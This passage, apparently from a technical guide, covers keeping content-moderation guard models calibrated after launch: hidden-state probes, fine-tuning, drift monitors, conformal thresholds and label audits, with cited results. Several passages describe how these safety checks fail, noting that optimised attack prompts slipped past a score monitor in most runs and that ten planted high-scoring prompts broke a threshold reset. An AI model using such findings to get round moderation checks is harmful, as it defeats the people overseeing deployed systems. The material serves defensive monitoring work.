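1. Run the guard model on labeled examples and save each verdict and hidden state.
2. Divide the examples by verdict.
3. For each verdict, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the hidden state whether the verdict agrees with the policy label.
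4. Fit a Platt curve to each regression's output on separate examples.
5. On new traffic, reverse a verdict if its estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5.

Wrong "safe" verdicts are missed violations, and wrong "unsafe" ones are false alarms. Different features may predict these two errors, in which case a single probe, with one set of weights, can't predict both well. Using a separate probe for each verdict improved agreement with the policy over a single probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Also fitting a separate Platt curve for each verdict made almost no further difference.

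The tests covered three guard models and two datasets. Sandoval and Topcu also fitted the same kind of probe using only the guard model's score, to check whether the hidden state was necessary. In the table, agreement is the share of final verdicts that match the policy label, and the last two columns give the share of initially missed unsafe items that each probe caught. All values are percentages.

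| Guard model and dataset | Agreement, uncorrected | Agreement, score probe | Agreement, hidden-state probe | Caught, score probe | Caught, hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4 | 87.6 | 92.6 | 22.4 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 38.3 |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 9.9 | 34.6 |
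| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 3.1 | 29.1 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 44.5 | 54.6 |

The score probe is close to ordinary recalibration, with one curve for each verdict. It stayed within 5.1 points of the hidden-state probe on agreement, but in three of the six cases it was no better than leaving the guard model uncorrected. It also caught 10 to 48 points fewer of the missed items. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed items tend to have confident "safe" scores, which do little to show where the verdicts are wrong. The violations scored below 0.1 in the invented deployment pose the same problem.

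A text classifier that used only word and character patterns caught at least 21.6 points fewer of the missed items than the hidden-state probe in every case. An operator without access to the hidden state therefore can't expect a simple text classifier to replace the probe.

The method also helped with a rule that was new to two of the guard models. Under this rule, a chatbot violates the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver detected violations of this rule about 12 points less often than violations of rules from their training. The probes raised detection to within 1.8 points of the level for the familiar rules. A larger gap remained on WildGuardMix.

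These results used 23 to 33 times the operator's budget of 400 labels. According to the paper's appendix, 45% of each dataset went to training the probes and 35% to calibrating them, or about 13,100 examples in total for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 for WildGuardMix. The study's 300-label updates for changes in traffic add to an initial training set of this kind rather than replacing it. A probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 400 labels perfectly, including the errors in them, so training on so few would require a strong penalty on the weights. Sandoval and Topcu didn't test how well that works.

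To reduce the cost of labeling, Sandoval and Topcu had GPT-5-Nano apply the written policy. This makes thousands of labels affordable, but the probes also learn GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. When they compared the corrected verdicts with human labels instead, agreement rose in four cases and fell in two. For example, it rose from 89.2% to 92.2% for Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF and fell from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard on WildGuardMix.

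GPT-5-Nano matched only 93% of those human labels, while WildGuard matched 98.7%, partly because it had trained on most of those examples. The correction therefore moved WildGuard toward a less accurate judge. An operator who trains a probe on a language model's labels should reserve the human labels for deciding whether to use the probe.

The probe would also add false alarms on live traffic, where violations are rarer. Beaver's false-positive rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 1.8% to 8.8% with the probe. In the invented deployment, a seven-point increase would add about 6,900 false alarms a day. The operator can correct the probe's probabilities for the lower prevalence, but the probe would then reverse fewer "safe" verdicts and catch fewer violations.

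Calibrating the probe for "safe" verdicts takes especially many labels when violations are rare. Sandoval and Topcu advise reconsidering the form of the Platt curve with fewer than about 100 calibration examples, or fewer than 15 in the rarer class. If the guard model's cutoff is 0.1, only 0.5% of its "safe" verdicts in the deployment are wrong, so finding 15 wrong verdicts means labeling about 3,000 random examples from the lowest band.

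### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the guard model itself, so it can help when neither the score nor the hidden state separates the operator's violations from safe messages. It requires the weights, a GPU and enough labeled examples to train the model and test it.

After adding disinformation to Llama Guard 3's traffic, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the model on 480 examples with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training took about six minutes on one GPU. The table gives the results on 3,420 other examples, with and without probes refitted to the new traffic. The fine-tuned results are averages over five training runs.

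| System | Unsafe items caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original with refitted probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned with refitted probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

The fine-tuned model caught about six points more of the unsafe items than the original but also flagged more safe ones, which could also happen with a lower threshold. With refitted probes, it caught only half a point more of the unsafe items than the original. Sandoval and Topcu therefore say the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

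The 480 training examples weren't typical of live traffic either. If their mix matched the test set's, about 95 were unsafe. Finding that many violations in the invented deployment would take about 4,800 labels on randomly sampled traffic, although sampling by score band would find nearly as many with 400 labels.

Larger changes can need far more data. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. Other tasks need less data. In the earlier comparison, 500 training labels were nearly enough for a Qwen model. An operator can train on half of the available labels, then on all of them, and compare the errors on separate test examples. If the error is lower with all the labels, collecting more is likely to help.

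Fine-tuning is a poor choice for a policy that changes often. Piao and colleagues found that image guard models trained on a single policy did much worse under unfamiliar ones and often lost some of their general ability to follow instructions. To avoid this, they trained their own model on images paired with different written policies and rewarded verdicts that matched the policy shown. SingGuard's developers did something similar with about 3.1 million examples, more than most operators could collect.

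Fine-tuning also invalidates the old recalibration curve and conformal thresholds, because the same message now gets a different score. The operator can fit a new curve and thresholds by rescoring the existing calibration messages, but only if those messages weren't in the training set. A model is usually overconfident on examples it was trained on, so a curve fitted to them would understate its errors on new traffic.

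## How calibration decays after launch and when to relabel

Events other than fine-tuning can also invalidate a recalibration curve or a conformal threshold. The table lists the common ones and what each leaves intact.

| What changes | Effect on the scores of live traffic | What still holds | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | More or fewer high scores | Limits on the false-positive and miss rates, if each class looks as before | One number added to the log-odds |
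| Topics and wording | Usually visible | Nothing for certain | New labels, or sometimes new weights for old ones |
| The operator's policy | None | Labels the revised rule doesn't affect | New labels for old messages |
| The guard model | Usually visible | All old labels | New scores for old messages |
| Attackers' methods | Small if the attack works | The limit on false positives | Labeled examples of the new attack |

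### New versions of the guard model

Operators who run a guard model from its weights decide when to replace it, but a hosted service can change without their consent. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on category scores "may need recalibration over time". The upgrade Kivlichan announced calibrated the scores to reflect likelihood, so a cutoff chosen for the old scores could give different error rates on the new ones.

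In *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, AWS told users of its video moderation to review the new labels and confidence scores and adjust their software if necessary. In May 2024, AWS began moving accounts to the new version automatically unless customers had asked for a four-week extension. The update also rearranged categories, moving explosions from "Visually Disturbing" to "Violence", so a filter for violence would start catching them even with the same threshold. Neither company's guide explains how to choose new thresholds.

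Google gave less warning about changes to Perspective API, the toxicity classifier. It retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog, and the service closes at the end of 2026, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier, and the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of this fall may come from the dataset's sampling, which took equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of the old score and so favored text that the old model overrated.

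Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set and rescore it regularly. An operator can do the same by rescoring a fixed set of 100 messages every day. Because the text never changes, a shift in the scores larger than the usual variation between runs means the service has changed.

A new model version can change error rates a lot while barely changing how well the scores rank messages. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on language models' hidden states and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the language model but kept the probe and threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the invented deployment would mean about 14,800 false alarms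 a day instead of 990. AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the change in false positives.

Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold required no new labels and returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase. But the stored prompts need protection, because when Shire and Kim replaced 10 prompts in a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

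The operator can refit the recalibration curve by running the new version on the 400 labeled messages, as after fine-tuning. But if the operator sampled those messages by the old version's score bands, the new fit needs the sampling weights, because selection did not depend on the new score. The weights make the fitted intercept much less certain.

Refitting can't fix every update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change in language models that grade research proposals. If all scores move but keep their order, recalibration is enough. If the order changes, no function of the old score can reproduce the new one, and the user has to rescore the items. If the scores collapse onto a few values, the user should withhold the new version. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each.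 The paper's check for these problems takes about 200 model calls. An operator could face a similar collapse after switching to a guard model that reasons before its verdict, like the one Na tested.

### Monitoring scores without labels

Changes in traffic come without an announcement, so the operator has to look for them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares recent scores with a frozen reference sample from launch:

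D = the largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)| over all scores s

Here F(s) is the share of messages that score at or below s. In the earlier example, a wave of abuse raised prevalence in the invented deployment from 2% to 6%. The share of messages scoring below 0.1 fell from 95.0% to 92.1%, and the share scoring below 0.9 fell from 99.0% to 97.6%. If the gap is largest at 0.1, D is 0.029.

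Chance also produces gaps. For two samples of n messages each from the same traffic, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.19 for samples of 100 and 0.006 for samples of 100,000, so the wave would be undetectable in a window of 100 messages but clear in a full day's traffic. A full day would also show harmless differences between weekdays and weekends, so the operator should set the alarm level from several weeks of ordinary D values instead of this formula.

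In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

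The monitor passed in 86.8% of 800 runs. A run counted as a pass if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 messages, or about 35 seconds in the invented deployment.

This was an easy test, because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When Leong simulated a smaller change, the monitor detected it 80% of the time only if at least 20% of messages came from the new source. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 messages. But two runs of that test on mixed harmless traffic gave false-alarm rates of about 7% and 100%, and Leong could not reconcile the two rates.

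False alarms are the main practical problem. The KS monitor gave a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-message streams, depending on the classifier. The invented deployment receives 100,000 messages a day, equal to 200 such streams, so similar rates would mean roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily. For one classifier, mixing ordinary chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations raised the rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level using a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

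A score monitor can't detect a policy revision. If the operator in the fiction example forbids explicit fiction, violations more than double, but every message keeps its score and D stays at zero. A guard model that reads the policy in its prompt is an exception, since new wording can change its scores. The operator knows when it revised the policy, but a gradual change in how reviewers interpret the same policy is harder to notice. Relabeling some old messages with each new batch would reveal it.

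Successful attacks are also hard to detect, because the classifier scores the harmful messages as if they were harmless. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an attack algorithm had optimized to fool one of the classifiers. The monitor tracking that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, which reused the same 22 prompts.

### Reweighting old labels

Under covariate shift, old labels are still correct, but the mix of labeled messages no longer matches current traffic. Weighted conformal prediction, which also corrects for oversampling, can weight each labeled message by its type's share of new traffic divided by that type's share of old traffic. If questions about medication rise from 10% to 30% of messages, each old medication question gets a weight of 3 and every other message gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

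When nobody knows which topics changed, these weights have to be estimated. The usual method is to train a logistic regression on message embeddings to tell new messages from old ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the predicted odds that a message is new are an estimate of its weight. A labeled message with a 75% predicted chance of being new gets a weight of 3.

For three of Leong's four classifiers, this method failed without any visible error. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 numbers each, but Leong had only 300 old messages and 200 new ones. With so many coefficients, the regression separated the two groups perfectly and gave every old message almost no chance of being new. The software raised the resulting tiny weights to its minimum of 0.1, so they were all equal and had no effect. The effective sample size was therefore about 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign.

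A regression can separate messages this way even when the traffic hasn't changed. For one classifier, Leong split messages from a single source at random and trained the regression to tell the halves apart. The regression was 94% accurate on the messages it was trained on but no better than chance on other messages. An operator should therefore test the regression on held-out messages before using its weights.

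Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis partly repaired the method. After a shift to known jailbreaks, compression raised the share of plausible-label sets that contained the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models.

These gains may be less useful than they look. A set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" always counts as correct, and Leong did not measure how many sets contained both. The old messages were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the mix of labels as well as the messages. Leong tested the compressed version only on this kind of shift.

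### Auditing with labels

A random audit avoids these assumptions because people judge current messages under the current policy. But operators may struggle to decide when the results are bad enough to act on. An operator who tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year if nothing changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that allows repeated checks. The operator chooses a measure of loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerated increase ε:

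1. Use the launch labels to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the average loss at launch.
2. After each new label or batch, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since launch, using a method whose guarantee holds at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

If the loss has not risen by more than ε, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen δ, such as 5%. The test allows labels to arrive late and traffic to keep changing while it runs. Unlike a score monitor, it is unlikely to raise an alarm over changes that don't increase the loss. The loss must have an upper limit, so the test can use the Brier score but not log loss.

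The average since launch responds slowly to a late change because it still includes months of good results. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps. With a new test every week and δ = 1%, that is at least 100 weeks.

The error rate is a poor measure of loss in the invented deployment. Flagging everything above 0.1 gives an error rate of 4.0%, while flagging nothing gives 2.0%. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the average loss per message is 0.078 at launch and 0.163 during the wave of abuse. This doubling is hard to confirm with 400 random labels from each period, because the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. An ordinary one-time test would need about 1,300 labels from each period to detect it 80% of the time, and a sequential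 test usually needs more.

Checking the curve within one score band takes far fewer labels. The wave raises the share of violations in the middle band from 20% to 44%. Comparing 50 new labels from that band with 100 from launch would reveal the rise about nine times in ten.

### Updating the threshold after every label

Online conformal methods, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjust the threshold continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. A simple version for false positives changes the threshold after each message that people label safe:

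new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − α)

Here α is the target false-positive rate, γ is a step size, and e is 1 if the system flagged the message and 0 if it didn't. With α = 1% and γ = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each correct pass lowers it by 0.0005. Adding up T updates gives

share flagged − α = (last threshold − first threshold) / (γT)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the rule moves the threshold back whenever it leaves that range, so the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, the share flagged is within one percentage point of its target after 2,100 labeled safe messages. The bound holds for any sequence of messages, even one chosen by an attacker.

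The guarantee covers only the average over the labeled messages, so a good week can offset a bad one. The labels also have to come from a random sample of flagged and passed messages. If the operator learns about errors only when blocked users complain, every update raises the threshold. A similar rule can control the miss rate, but it updates only on labeled violations, which are so rare that it would adapt very slowly.

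### One hundred simulated repairs

Sandoval and Topcu tested how many labels it takes to repair a system after an alarm. They used Llama Guard 3 with their probes, which reverse verdicts that probably conflict with the operator's policy. In each of 100 episodes, they gradually added one of ten harm categories that were absent from the probes' training data.

After an alarm, they labeled 300 messages, refitted the probes and checked the result on a separate set of 300 labels. A repair passed if, compared with before the drift, recall was no more than five percentage points lower and the false-positive rate was no more than five points higher. If a repair failed, they added another 300 labels and tried again, up to four attempts in all.

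The procedure repaired 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median episode of all 100 used 600 labels, including the 300 for the check, and the maximum was 1,500. With no limit on labels except the available data, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 still failed after 1,817 to 3,720 labels, so a higher limit would have fixed only some of the failures.

The check was imprecise because its recall estimates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the five-point tolerance. Even if the earlier recall were known exactly, a system that had lost no recall would fail the check 5% to 24% of the time, and one that had lost ten points would pass equally often. In one episode recorded as a failure, the original guard model with refitted probes met the standard on a larger set of 2,820 messages. Passing also did not require higher recall, which rose in 44 of the 79 successful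 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of attacks on the same deployment, adding the new attack traffic to the monitor's reference sample after each repair. Three sequences ended when a repair failed, and two ended with an attack that raised no alarm. By the end of the longest sequence, more than half of the reference sample was attack traffic. Leong recommends updating the reference regularly during long deployments to limit false alarms from harmless drift. Operators who do this should also keep comparing scores with the launch sample, because that comparison still shows slow changes that an updated reference hides.

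A KS monitor on Llama Guard's scores also detected every attack in a separate test of 100 runs, so the alarm doesn't have to come from the probes. It raised the alarm once attacks reached a median of 13.4% of traffic, compared with 11.5% for the probes' monitor. On 90 harmless streams, it raised no alarms, while the probes' monitor raised 14.

### A recurring label budget

The 600-label median would not apply to the hypothetical deployment. One 300-label check in the experiment had 47 violations, but 300 random messages from the deployment would include about six, leaving recall with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The check alone would need about 2,400 random labels to find 47 violations. More realistically, the operator can refit the curve with 400 labels sampled by score band and check the share of violations in the upper two bands.

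Suppose the operator audits 100 messages a month: 50 from the middle band, 30 from the upper band and 20 old messages to check whether reviewers' standards have changed. That is 1,200 labels a year. Two refits of 400 labels each bring the total to 2,000, five times the launch budget. While the audits show no change, the operator can add the audit labels to the calibration set. If the labeling standard changes, the operator should fit the curve only to labels that reflect the new standard.

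This schedule would miss an attack that produces low scores. Suppose attackers find a method that adds 1,000 violations a day scoring below 0.1, which triples the share of violations there to 1.5%. Even if the operator knows the old share exactly, it takes about 500 random labels from the lowest band to have a 78% chance of detecting the increase. User reports, or a language model that selects suspicious messages for people to read, could find examples sooner, but neither would show how common the attack is.

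Some events justify relabeling before the next audit. After a policy revision, reviewers should immediately relabel the stored messages that the new rule affects. A product launch in a new country or for a new age group calls for a fresh sample, because the old one contains few messages like the new traffic. After a score alarm, the operator can label 50 messages from the band whose share changed most to check whether the curve still holds there before doing a full refit.
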